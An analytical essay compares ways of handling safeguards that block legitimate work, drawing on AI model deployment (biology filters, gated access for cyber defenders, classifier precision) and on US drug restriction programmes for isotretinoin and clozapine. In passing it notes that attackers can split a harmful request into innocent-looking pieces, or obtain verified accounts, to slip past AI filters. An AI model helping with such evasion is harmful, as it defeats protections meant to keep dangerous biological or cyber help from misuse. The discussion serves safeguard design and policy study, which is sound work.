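# Restricting Use Instead of Weakening Safeguards: Lessons from Medicine and Product Safety for AI Deployment

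## The choices when a safeguard blocks too much legitimate work

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, behind a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. The filter also blocked many harmless questions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it let the company offer the model for everything else.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a product less likely to cause harm, such as a blood test before a prescription or a filter on an AI model. Almost every safeguard also blocks some people who mean no harm, and these mistaken blocks are called false positives. Safety friction is the total burden a safeguard places on legitimate users, including blocked work, delay, paperwork and lost access. The obvious way to reduce friction is to weaken the safeguard, but an organisation can instead keep the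 safeguard and restrict use of the product. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and aircraft did this long before AI companies faced the problem.

### Six options

Loosening a safeguard makes it catch less misuse across all users. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that the company would aim its content filters at illegal and high-severity material, act on lesser violations only after a user reported them, and require much higher confidence before removing a post. He acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". In May Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of rule-breaking content had barely changed in most areas. An exception was violent and graphic content, whose prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07%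 to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise both to an increase in sharing and to its own effort to make fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US mistakes were down by more than 75% and that violent content on Facebook had increased again, this time because of the company's own changes.

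These figures are Meta's own counts, but they moved in the direction Zuckerberg had predicted. Many people would accept this tradeoff on a social network, where a typical miss is an offensive post. It looks much worse where a single miss could help someone make a pathogen.

Narrowing means keeping the safeguard unchanged but allowing the product for fewer tasks, places or conditions. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5 when it stopped allowing people to use it for biology. Nearly all the inconvenience falls on people who work in the restricted area, and a vaccine researcher loses as much access as someone trying to make a poison.

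With gated access, an organisation restricts use by user rather than by task, allowing the product, or a less restricted version of it, only to people or institutions it has checked. Human escalation sends uncertain cases to a person, who decides whether to go ahead. This takes up someone's time with every doubtful case, whereas gated access usually requires only one check per user, when they apply.

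Withdrawal takes the product away from everyone, and an organisation may resort to it because it has no way to restrict who uses the product. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

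The remaining option is to build a more precise safeguard, which blocks less legitimate work without missing more harm. For AI models, the safeguard is often a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as risky. Moving the classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or misses only by increasing the other, but training it to make finer distinctions can reduce both. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more precise safeguard for security work, rating each prompt on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence. Refusing by topic is too crude here because security work is dual use, meaning that the same help can serve protection or harm.

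Anthropic tried something similar in August 2026. It rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, described the benign uses in detail, and retrained the system. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. But users can't tell whether a classifier has become more precise or just looser, since both mean fewer blocks. Telling the difference requires a count of the harm it misses, which Anthropic didn't give with the update. It wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Improving precision also takes time, and Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

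Organisations combine these options. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic did so at the June launch. The company narrowed public use by sending blocked requests to an older, less capable model (a fallback), and it gated access for specialists by giving a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. It also promised to make its safeguards more precise later.

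### Restricted approval and the drug law of 2007

US drug regulation contains one of the most detailed legal versions of the same idea. Under restricted approval, a regulator allows a product to be sold only under stated conditions of use. Manufacturers first ran such programmes voluntarily, educating patients and doctors and limiting distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act, which empowered the agency to require these programmes and named them Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS).

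A REMS can consist of little more than a leaflet for patients and letters to doctors. The heavier conditions are called "elements to assure safe use". The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* allows the FDA to impose them only on an effective drug with a serious risk that would otherwise lead the agency to refuse or withdraw approval. So the first comparison is between restricted sale and no sale at all. If the FDA first approved the drug without such conditions, it must also find that lighter measures, such as the leaflets and letters, are not sufficient to mitigate the risk. The conditions must be commensurate with the specific risk and must not unduly burden access to the drug, particularly for people who have life-threatening diseases or functional limitations, or who live in rural or underserved areas. Within 30 days of imposing a condition, the FDA must also publish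 an explanation of how the condition will reduce the risk.

There are six of these elements. The FDA can require training or certification for doctors who prescribe the drug, and certification for pharmacies that dispense it. It can restrict dispensing to particular settings, such as hospitals. It can require evidence of safe conditions, typically a laboratory result, before the drug is dispensed. It can also require that each patient be monitored, and that each be enrolled in a registry, which lets the manufacturer follow patients during treatment and sometimes afterwards. The examples in FDA's *What's in a REMS?* include periodic eye tests for a drug that may damage vision, and a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy dispenses a drug that can cause birth defects.

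On paper, certification usually requires training as well as a signature. FDA's *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting* (2013) describes programmes in which doctors typically studied training material, sometimes took a multiple-choice test, and then signed a form acknowledging the risks and accepting the programme's rules. One programme temporarily excluded doctors who failed the test three times. Pharmacies were certified as whole establishments, each under a named representative. Under the strictest programmes, pharmacy staff check at the counter that the doctor is certified, the patient is enrolled and the test result is in, and they can withhold the drug if any of these is missing.

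A REMS can also limit who may give a drug for one use without adding conditions to its other uses. For a group of medicines that stimulate red blood cell production, the FDA required certification only of those who wanted to give them to cancer patients, because the risk in question was specific to those patients.

### Sorting users of AI models

The case for gating access to AI models is that a filter cannot identify who is making a request from its text alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could ask it in exactly the same words, so a filter that reads only the words must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of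 innocent-looking ones. Asking users for their reasons helps little because anyone can invent one in the chat, whereas an identity document or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

Wybitul proposes that the developer sort sensitive answers into categories by risk, assign a form of verification to each category, and check the user's credentials whenever an answer falls into one. If the classification is doubtful, the answer could go through extra safety review before the user sees it. Identity checks cost under $2 per user, and Wybitul estimates that even a very crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the proposal ties real names to questions, which invites surveillance, and it shuts out researchers in countries where the relevant certificate does not exist. In 2025, nobody had tested the design.

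Early restrictions on AI models limited access to a small group of users, which kept everyone else from using the harmless capabilities too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer offers the full model widely and checks a user's permission only when they try to use a dual-use capability.

How strictly to limit access depends on the model. In 2025, researchers working on AI and cybersecurity described three approaches. The first, promoting access, spreads a lower-risk capability as widely as possible and offers early access or financial incentives to defenders who would be slow to adopt it. The second, managing access, sets up tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get a model with very few safeguards, a vetted security researcher might get one that can demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable but won't plan an attack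 on a named target, and everyone else would get the ordinary filtered model. The third, denying by default, admits only a select few users and suits capabilities that would give a criminal group the reach of a state.

When access is strictly limited, attackers may still obtain similar abilities by stealing a model or waiting for an open one, while defenders without access go without. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are the most likely to be excluded, since they seldom have the security staff needed to qualify.

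### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are malicious, 40,000 are legitimate security work and 959,800 are ordinary. A strict filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests, 60% of the security work and 0.5% of the ordinary requests. A loosened filter blocks 70%, 20% and 0.1%, respectively. A third policy keeps the strict filter but exempts verified users, who send 70% of the security work and 2% of the malicious requests. For simplicity, the example assumes that all ordinary requests go through the strict filter, including those from verified users.

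| | Strict filter | Loosened filter | Strict filter with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requests blocked | 24,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Ordinary requests blocked | 4,799 | 960 | 4,799 |
| All legitimate requests blocked | about 28,800 | about 8,960 | about 12,000 |
| Malicious requests let through | 10 | 60 | about 14 |

With the gate, the 12,000 security requests from unverified users still face the strict filter, which blocks 60% of them, or 7,200. All four malicious requests from verified accounts get through, as do 5% of the other 196, for a total of 13.8. Compared with the strict filter alone, the gate frees about 16,800 legitimate requests and lets in roughly four more malicious ones. Loosening the filter frees about 19,800 and lets in 50 more. Anyone who prefers loosening to the gate must think that freeing another 66 or so legitimate requests is worth letting in one more malicious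 one.

This result hangs on the 2%. Let *v* be the share of malicious requests that come from verified accounts. The gate then lets through all of that share and 5% of the rest:

200 × [*v* + 0.05 × (1 − *v*)] = 10 + 190*v*

The loosened filter lets through 60 malicious requests. The gate lets through the same number when 190*v* = 50, so *v* is about 0.26. If verified accounts send more than about 26% of the malicious requests, the gate lets through more of them than the loosened filter does.

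The total of 200 cancels out of the calculation, so the break-even share doesn't depend on how rare malicious users are. It depends on how much the rival filter has been loosened. If a milder loosening still caught 90% of malicious requests, the gate would lose its advantage at a share of only about 5%. The share, *v*, will also change over time. Attackers stopped by the filter have good reason to buy, steal or talk their way into verified accounts, so the share measured in the first month may be a poor guide to the share in the twelfth.

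In the table, the gate still blocks more legitimate requests than loosening the filter does, mainly because ordinary users remain under the strict filter. It would block fewer only if verified users accounted for more than about 83% of the security work. Their share won't get near that figure if the gate is slow or expensive to pass, but making it easy to pass is likely to raise *v*. Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement where the filter would otherwise refuse, since the user gains an option and safety need not suffer. Users do gain an option in the example, but safety is maintained only if the checks turn away nearly every attacker.

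With the same numbers, a person reviewing everything the strict filter blocked would face about 29,000 requests, of which 190, or about one in 150, were malicious. At five minutes each, the work would take about 2,400 hours, most of it spent approving harmless requests, and the reviewer's attention would probably flag. A more precise filter that caught as many malicious requests as the strict one, with as few false positives as the loosened one, would block 8,960 legitimate requests and miss only 10 malicious ones. This would be better than either the gate or loosening the filter, if someone could build it in time.

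### Five questions for any restriction

The same five questions apply to a restriction on a drug, an aircraft or an AI model, even though these products have little in common. The answers provide the quantities that a writer would have to assume in an invented example.

The organisation can restrict use by task, type of user, place or condition, such as having had a recent blood test. This choice determines who bears the inconvenience.

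Under a REMS, the manufacturer designs and runs the programme, pharmacy staff often check that its requirements are met, and the FDA reviews the results. The manufacturer and the pharmacy both earn money when the sale goes ahead. An AI developer that vets its own customers has a similar conflict of interest, usually with no counterpart to the FDA reviewing the results.

Leakage is the use of a restricted product by people, or for purposes, outside the restriction. It includes use by a malicious person with a verified account, and a doctor prescribing a restricted drug to a patient who doesn't meet its conditions. Leakage is the hardest of the five to measure because the people responsible for it have reason to hide it.

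Counting blocked requests or refused prescriptions is a first step in measuring how much legitimate work a safeguard prevents. These counts leave out people who never applied because the form was too long or the nearest certified pharmacy was too far away.

Some drug restrictions come with a timetable for review. The manufacturer must assess a REMS by 18 months and by three years after approval, and again in the seventh year, and the FDA can ask for assessments more often. After three years the agency may drop the assessments if it finds that the manufacturer is managing the risk adequately. The manufacturer can propose changing or removing a condition at any time if it gives a reason, and the FDA can order it to submit a change. AI companies have mostly stated intentions instead of setting timetables. When Anthropic blocked biology in Fable 5, it hoped to narrow the restriction "as soon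 as possible", but it gave no date and no test that the model would have to pass. Staged deployment, in which a developer releases a product in steps and checks for misuse before each wider release, would provide such a test if the developer set the criteria in advance. Most REMS programmes have ended, with 67 of the 312 on record still active when RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024) appeared.

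## Isotretinoin: preventing pregnancies by registering every patient

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, can cure severe acne when other treatments have failed, usually in a single course of 15 to 20 weeks. It can also cause severe defects of the skull, face, brain and heart in a fetus if taken during pregnancy, in any amount and even for a short time. These defects may occur in up to 20–30% of exposed fetuses, according to *A Multicenter Cohort Study Evaluating the Teratogenic Effects of Isotretinoin on Neonates*. Many patients who want the drug are women in their teens and twenties, so US regulators have spent four decades trying to keep it available to them while preventing exposure during pregnancy.

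### From warnings to a registry

When the FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982, the controls were a warning on the label and letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer, Roche, added consent forms, educational material and surveys. These measures were voluntary, and many doctors and patients didn't follow them. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) reports that the manufacturer's assessment in 2000 found that 36% of women of childbearing age had started the drug without a pregnancy test.

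The next programme, the System to Manage Accutane-Related Teratogenicity (SMART), began in early 2002. Doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that the patient had received counselling and had tested negative for pregnancy. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of women who received a stickered prescription said they had not had a test. The pharmacist could check only for the sticker. In SMART's first year there were 120 exposed pregnancies, compared with 127 the year before, while prescriptions fell by 23%, according to Pink Sheet's *Accutane Pregnancy Exposure May Have Increased Under Risk Management Plan, FDA Says*. On those figures, exposures per prescription rose by almost a quarter.

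The FDA and the manufacturers then replaced the sticker with a central database called iPLEDGE, which became mandatory on 1 March 2006 and formally became a REMS in 2010. Every wholesaler, doctor, pharmacy and patient must register, including male patients. By 2023 it was the largest REMS in the country, with more than 20,000 doctors, 50,000 pharmacies and 300,000 new patients a year.

### One month in iPLEDGE

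Under the rules that applied before the changes planned for November 2026, a doctor enrolled a patient who could become pregnant after one negative test. The patient agreed to use two forms of contraception or to abstain from sex, and then had to wait 30 days. A second test followed, during the first five days of the menstrual cycle, when the patient was least likely to be pregnant. From then on, every month's supply required the same steps:

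1. The patient gave a sample for a pregnancy test at a certified laboratory, which started a seven-day clock.
2. The doctor counselled the patient and entered the negative result and the patient's contraceptive methods on the iPLEDGE website.
3. The patient logged in, answered questions about the drug's risks and entered the same methods. If the main method didn't match the doctor's entry, the pharmacy could not dispense the drug.
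4. The pharmacist requested authorisation through the system. If every entry was in place, the pharmacist received an authorisation number and a date after which the prescription was void.
5. The patient collected at most 30 days' supply before the seven days ran out.

A patient who missed the first deadline had to wait until 19 days after the previous pregnancy test to take another, but one who missed a later deadline could retest at once. Patients also took a test after the last dose and another a month later.

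The process is much harder to evade than a sticker, because the pharmacist can't dispense the drug on the doctor's word alone. But it still relies on the patient's word about contraception, and nobody can check a promise of abstinence. The programme also does little to limit the drug to the patients who need it most, because it doesn't require proof that the acne is severe. When iPLEDGE began, many prescriptions appeared to be for milder acne or for patients who hadn't tried other treatments, according to Abroms, Maibach and Lyon-Daniel in *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*

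### Did exposures fall?

The most careful before-and-after comparison comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system that could check its patients' medical records. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham et al., 2011) covers all 8,344 women of childbearing potential who filled a prescription at Kaiser in California between March 2004 and February 2008. The women had 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.69). The study's model estimated that the risk was 24% lower under iPLEDGE, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 61% higher.

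The study was therefore too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the risk would require about 15,000 courses under each programme, roughly three times as many as Kaiser had in total. Kaiser may also have had less room to improve than other providers, because it had introduced its own rule linking the drug to a negative pregnancy test before iPLEDGE existed. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* found that more women took the tests after that earlier rule was introduced, but the exposure rate was 0.21% before the rule and 0.23% after it.

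In 2019, Elizabeth Tkachenko and colleagues counted pregnancies among isotretinoin users in the FDA's database of adverse events. They found 6,740 between 1997 and 2017, according to MDedge's *iPledge*. The annual count rose from 7 in 1997 to a peak of 768 in 2006, then fell to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 onwards.

These figures count reported pregnancies, and reporting changed over the period. Seven pregnancies in 1997 is implausibly few for a drug with such weak controls. The 2006 peak coincided with the start of iPLEDGE, which registered every patient and collected reports of pregnancies, so some of the rise probably came from better detection. For most years the researchers also didn't know how many women were taking the drug. *Tough restrictions have not stopped Accutane pregnancies* (McCullough, 2019) gives the rates for the years in which they did: 0.65% in 2006 and 0.33%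 in 2009, against an estimate of 0.29% under SMART. This doesn't show that iPLEDGE made matters worse, because SMART had no central registry to detect pregnancies.

The later decline is just as hard to attribute. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* mentions the national fall in teenage pregnancy and wider use of long-acting and emergency contraception. In an editorial that MDedge covered, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler wrote that doctors and patients may have grown tired of filing reports.

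The manufacturers, who run iPLEDGE jointly, report better results. In IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), they put the rate since 2017 at below one pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant. Their registry recorded 184 pregnancies among enrolled patients in the ten months to December 2021. At that rate, there were at least 184,000 such patients, compared with about 116,000 in 2009. Fewer reported pregnancies among many more patients is encouraging, although the count misses pregnant patients who stop treatment without telling anyone.

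| Place and programme | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 | How researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, SMART | 3.11 courses | Medical records |
| Kaiser, iPLEDGE to 2008 | 2.67 courses | Medical records |
| United States, iPLEDGE, 2006 | 6.5 patients | Reports to the FDA |
| United States, iPLEDGE, 2009 | 3.3 patients | Reports to the FDA |
| United States, iPLEDGE, since 2017 | under 1 patient | Manufacturers' registry |
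| Canada, voluntary programme, 1996–2011 | 3.1–6.2 patients | Administrative health data |

Canada's voluntary programme asks for consent, two pregnancy tests and two contraceptives, but nobody checks compliance before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a Canadian study that found a pregnancy rate of 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 during treatment, about the same as iPLEDGE's in its early years. The manufacturers told the FDA that the same study's rate during treatment was 16 to 24 per 1,000, which would make iPLEDGE look far better, but the rate reached 24.9 only when researchers extended the follow-up by as much as 42 weeks. The comparison is rough because the Canadian researchers searched health records, while the US count depended on someone filing a report.

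The clearest evidence of benefit is the number of pregnancies iPLEDGE caught before treatment. Over its first 16 years, at least 516 patients, or about 32 a year, tested negative at first and then positive after the 30-day wait, so they never received the drug. A simple two-test rule might have caught many of these pregnancies too, but large numbers of patients skipped the tests under the earlier programmes.

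### Why pregnancies continued

A pregnancy test before each supply can stop a pregnant woman from receiving isotretinoin, but a woman can still conceive while taking it. In Kaiser's earlier programme, fetal exposure happened most often because the patient had not used two forms of contraception. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes prescription data from 2004 to 2008 in which contraceptive use among isotretinoin patients rose slightly when iPLEDGE began but did not change significantly over the longer period.

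More education would probably not have helped much. In the manufacturers' 2021 data, more than 96% of the patients who became pregnant had passed the monthly comprehension test on the first attempt, about the same share as among patients who did not become pregnant. Monthly pregnancy tests limited exposure to a median of 16.5 days in the cases where the registry had the dates, but even brief exposure can cause birth defects.

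Some doctors therefore wanted to change the programme's incentives. McCullough describes a proposal by the dermatologist Laura Ferris that patients who choose an implant or an intrauterine device, which almost never fail, should need fewer tests and no second contraceptive. Another idea was to supply emergency contraception with the prescription. Most of iPLEDGE's paperwork only documents conception, while either of these changes would make it less likely.

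### The comparison with thalidomide

Thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects around 1960. Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* recounts that the FDA approved the drug in 1998 under a restricted distribution programme much like the later iPLEDGE. Only certified doctors and pharmacies can supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Reports of exposed pregnancies under this programme have been very rare, which might suggest that the FDA handled thalidomide better than isotretinoin.

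Much of the difference comes from who takes each drug. Thalidomide's main use in the United States became multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that mostly affects people over 60, and few of the women who take it could become pregnant. If both programmes failed at the same rate, say three exposed pregnancies for every 1,000 patients who could become pregnant, a drug with 100,000 such patients would have 300 exposed pregnancies and a drug with 1,000 would have three.

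The patients also differ. Someone with cancer sees specialists often and has a strong reason to accept extra tests, whereas a healthy 22-year-old with acne has to fit them around work or college and can often try another treatment. People also recognise thalidomide's name as a warning. A fair comparison of the programmes would require the number of exposures per patient at risk, but too few such patients have taken thalidomide to estimate that rate precisely.

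When the at-risk group is small and hardly any patients are pregnant, false positives can make up a large share of the positive tests, and each one can interrupt cancer treatment. *Thalidomide use in the US* warns doctors to expect false positives for this reason.

### Missed deadlines and a failed website

iPLEDGE put much of its friction on patients who were not pregnant, including some who couldn't be. At first even men had to collect the drug within seven days, and the system locked them out for 23 days if they were late. The manufacturers removed that lockout in October 2006, at the FDA's direction. But doctors still had to record every month that they had counselled these patients, and a missing record remained the main reason that pharmacies could not dispense to them.

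McCullough reports a study of 418 patients in which 30% of white patients and 44% of non-white patients had delayed, interrupted or abandoned treatment because of the programme's logistics. Between 2017 and 2021, about 15–20% of patients who could become pregnant missed their first deadline and had to wait 19 days for another test. The tests after those waits found 12 pregnancies. If about half of the 300,000 or so new patients each year could become pregnant, more than 100,000 patients had to wait, so roughly one pregnancy was found for every 10,000 delays. An immediate second test would have found some of the 12 without the wait.

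The worst disruption came from the computer system. After the company that ran it decided to leave, the manufacturers moved all users to a new website on 13 December 2021. They could not transfer the encrypted passwords, and errors in merging the old records left many doctors, pharmacists and patients unable to log in. Callers overwhelmed the help line. Pharmacists could also no longer use their old software to get each authorisation number, so they had to use the new website or the help line.

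Because no pharmacist could dispense isotretinoin without an authorisation number, a fault in one website interrupted treatment across the country, for men as well as women. The seven-day limit made the delays worse. The FDA had made the database compulsory but depended on private companies to repair it. Its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a running log of updates, shows that the agency proposed two temporary solutions and that the manufacturers replied that they couldn't introduce either quickly. A month after the launch, the FDA said that most users had regained access but that much work remained.

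### The changes since 2023

In March 2023 the FDA asked two advisory committees how to reduce the burden. Its staff wanted to end or space out the monthly counselling records for patients who couldn't become pregnant, but they opposed home pregnancy tests. Patients could use home tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the number of reported pregnancies stayed stable, but the staff pointed out that nobody knew how many patients had used them and that some had falsified the results. Most committee members voted to change both the counselling rule and the 19-day wait, according to MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting*.

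In November 2023 the FDA went further than its staff had recommended. It ordered the manufacturers to abolish the 19-day wait, to require counselling records only at enrolment for patients who couldn't become pregnant, and to let doctors accept home tests during and after treatment. Tests before treatment, which had prevented at least 516 exposures, must still take place in a medical setting. The FDA also told the manufacturers to stop collecting the outcomes of exposed pregnancies. At least a third of those pregnancies had been lost to follow-up, and the drug's effects were already well known, but the change leaves less information about the harm that the programme fails to prevent.

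The FDA didn't approve the revised programme until 9 February 2026. It set the start for August, then moved it to 15 November to allow more time for testing the computer system (FDA, *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026). In the meantime it chose not to enforce the ban on home tests during treatment, but that exemption didn't cover the 19-day wait. Patients could therefore still face that wait for almost three years after the FDA had decided it was unnecessary.

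## Clozapine: thirty-five years of compulsory blood tests

Between a fifth and a third of people with schizophrenia keep having delusions or hallucinations on standard antipsychotic drugs. Clozapine is the only drug with FDA approval for these patients, and those who can't get it may have no other drug that works. In the trial behind that approval, 30% of patients on clozapine responded within six weeks, compared with 4% of those on an older antipsychotic, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024).

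Clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, in which neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, fall below 500 per microlitre of blood. Older studies call this agranulocytosis. In 1975, six months after the drug reached Finland, 17 patients developed it and eight died, as Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026) recount in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*. Clozapine disappeared from the market in several countries, and the FDA didn't approve it until 1989.

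The early cases also suggested how doctors could use the drug more safely. Up to half of the patients died when doctors diagnosed the condition only after an infection had set in. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) reports no deaths when a blood test revealed the condition before infection and doctors stopped the drug promptly.

### No blood, no drug

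Clozapine went on sale in the United States in February 1990 under a rule that its manufacturer summed up as "no blood, no drug". Everyone who prescribed, dispensed or took the drug had to join the Clozaril National Registry, named after the brand. Patients needed a white cell count above 3,500 per microlitre to start treatment, and then a new count every week. The doctor sent each result to the pharmacist, who could dispense only a week's supply.

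If the count fell below 3,000, the doctor interrupted treatment and tested twice a week until it recovered. A patient whose count fell below 2,000 could never take clozapine again, and the registry checked every new patient against a list of these patients. In the first five years, it turned away 28 patients because of this check and later cleared 15 of them, according to *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths*.

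The FDA relaxed the schedule slowly. In 1997 its advisers recommended making tests optional after the first year, but the agency did not adopt that advice. From 1998 patients could move to a test every two weeks after six months, and from 2005 to one every four weeks after a year.

In 2015 the FDA lowered the thresholds for stopping the drug and let patients restart after severe neutropenia if their doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. It also set separate thresholds for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless tendency to low neutrophil counts that is common among people of African descent. For 25 years, false positives under the old thresholds had kept many of these patients, who were disproportionately Black, off clozapine even though their counts were normal for them.

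### The registry's first five years

Honigfeld and colleagues counted 99,502 patients who took clozapine under the registry's rules up to December 1994. Of these, 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it. Based on earlier experience, they would have expected 995 cases and up to 149 deaths.

The 995 is 1% of the patients, a rate the authors took from the low end of the 1–2% seen before the US launch. For the deaths, they used a fatality rate of about 20% from mianserin, an antidepressant that can cause the same condition. But 20% of 995 is 199, and their figure of 149 is only 15%. They don't explain the difference. Four of the five authors had worked for Novartis, the manufacturer, which ran the registry and funded the work through a grant.

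The claim that the registry prevented some 600 cases is doubtful. The calculation divided the cases by everyone who had ever taken the drug, including people who had started a few weeks earlier and hadn't yet been through the riskiest months. According to *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, an earlier US study followed patients for a full year and found agranulocytosis in 0.8% of them, close to the 1% that Honigfeld and colleagues expected without a registry. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, by a group of specialists called the European Clozapine Task Force, describes a meta-analysis of 108 studies in which the condition was equally common in studies from before and after blood monitoring began in 1990.

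Honigfeld and colleagues argued, however, that doctors who stopped the drug in time may have kept some patients from getting worse, because milder falls in white cells were about as common in the registry (2.95%) as in the earlier trials (2.8%). The meta-analysis makes it unlikely that stopping the drug often had this effect.

The evidence on deaths is better. About 3% of the registry's cases were fatal, compared with 35% of the 112 cases that doctors around the world had reported by the end of 1986. Weekly testing also finds patients who would have recovered without anyone noticing, which would lower the percentage even if the tests saved nobody, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Later studies also found few deaths among monitored patients. The meta-analysis estimated one death for every 7,700 users, and a study of 26,000 users in Australia and New Zealand found none.

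### How the risk falls with time

In the meta-analysis, 84% of cases occurred within 18 weeks of starting the drug and 89% within a year. In 1997 Novartis gave the FDA rates for 96,821 US patients, some of whom it had followed for more than five years. The table shows those rates and the number of blood tests doctors would have to do for each case under the weekly rule of 1990 and under the schedule in force since 2005.

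| Time on clozapine | Cases per 1,000 patient-years | Tests per case, weekly rule | Tests per case, schedule since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 | about 74,000 | about 25,000 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 | 130,000 | about 33,000 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 | 260,000 | about 65,000 |

The risk never reaches zero, and after 3.5 years it was still at least 30 times the rate in the general population. But a test in the fifth year was far less likely to find a problem than one in the second month. Similarly, *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports only two cases in 11,361 patient-years beyond the second year of treatment. US patients still had to be tested every month for as long as they took the drug.

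Novartis also estimated that if all testing stopped after six months, there would be 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. That was about the same as the rate for sulfasalazine and less than half the rate for ticlopidine, and doctors could prescribe both drugs without compulsory tests. On that comparison, the FDA was holding clozapine to a stricter standard than other drugs with a similar or higher risk.

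### Patients who went without

Just under 148,000 Americans collected clozapine from an outpatient pharmacy in 2023, while the FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million met the criteria for it, so at most 18% of eligible patients were taking it. Among veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder and a history of attempted suicide, 9% were taking it. Preusch and colleagues cite an international comparison in which use varied up to 300-fold between countries. Finland, where the eight patients had died, prescribed the most, and the United States was among the lower-ranking countries.

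Blood tests and paperwork explain only part of this. Clozapine can also cause seizures, inflammation of the heart and dangerous constipation, and doctors have to raise the dose slowly. In Germany, which never had a REMS, prescribing didn't increase between 2012 and 2022 even though new guidelines favoured the drug, according to *Clozapine prescribing in Germany*.

A missed test could harm patients already taking the drug, because stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back, and after a gap the patient has to restart at a lower dose. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports that at a public hearing in 2024, clinicians, patients and relatives blamed delays under the REMS for relapses, hospital stays and some suicide attempts.

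Patients seem to live longer on clozapine despite its dangers. Honigfeld and colleagues summarise an analysis of 67,072 registered patients in which overall mortality was lower among those taking the drug, because far fewer of them killed themselves. That comparison may overstate clozapine's benefit, since people often stop a drug when they are getting worse. A randomised trial avoided this problem by assigning 956 patients at high risk of suicide to clozapine or to olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Within two years, 24% of the clozapine group and 32% of the olanzapine group had made a serious suicide attempt or been hospitalised because of imminent risk.

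The blood tests themselves may have helped prevent suicides. Honigfeld and colleagues suggested that seeing a health worker every week gave patients a chance to get help before they acted on suicidal plans.

### A rule that the FDA stopped enforcing

By 2008 the brand and generic versions of clozapine were divided among six registries, and doctors had to enrol in each one they used. In 2015 the FDA replaced them with a single REMS. Problems moving the records of 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients left many patients unable to get their drug. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused clozapine if the system required a recent blood count. Many of them had probably taken the test, but their doctors hadn't entered the result. The FDA therefore never enforced that requirement, so the "no blood, no drug" rule no longer strictly applied.

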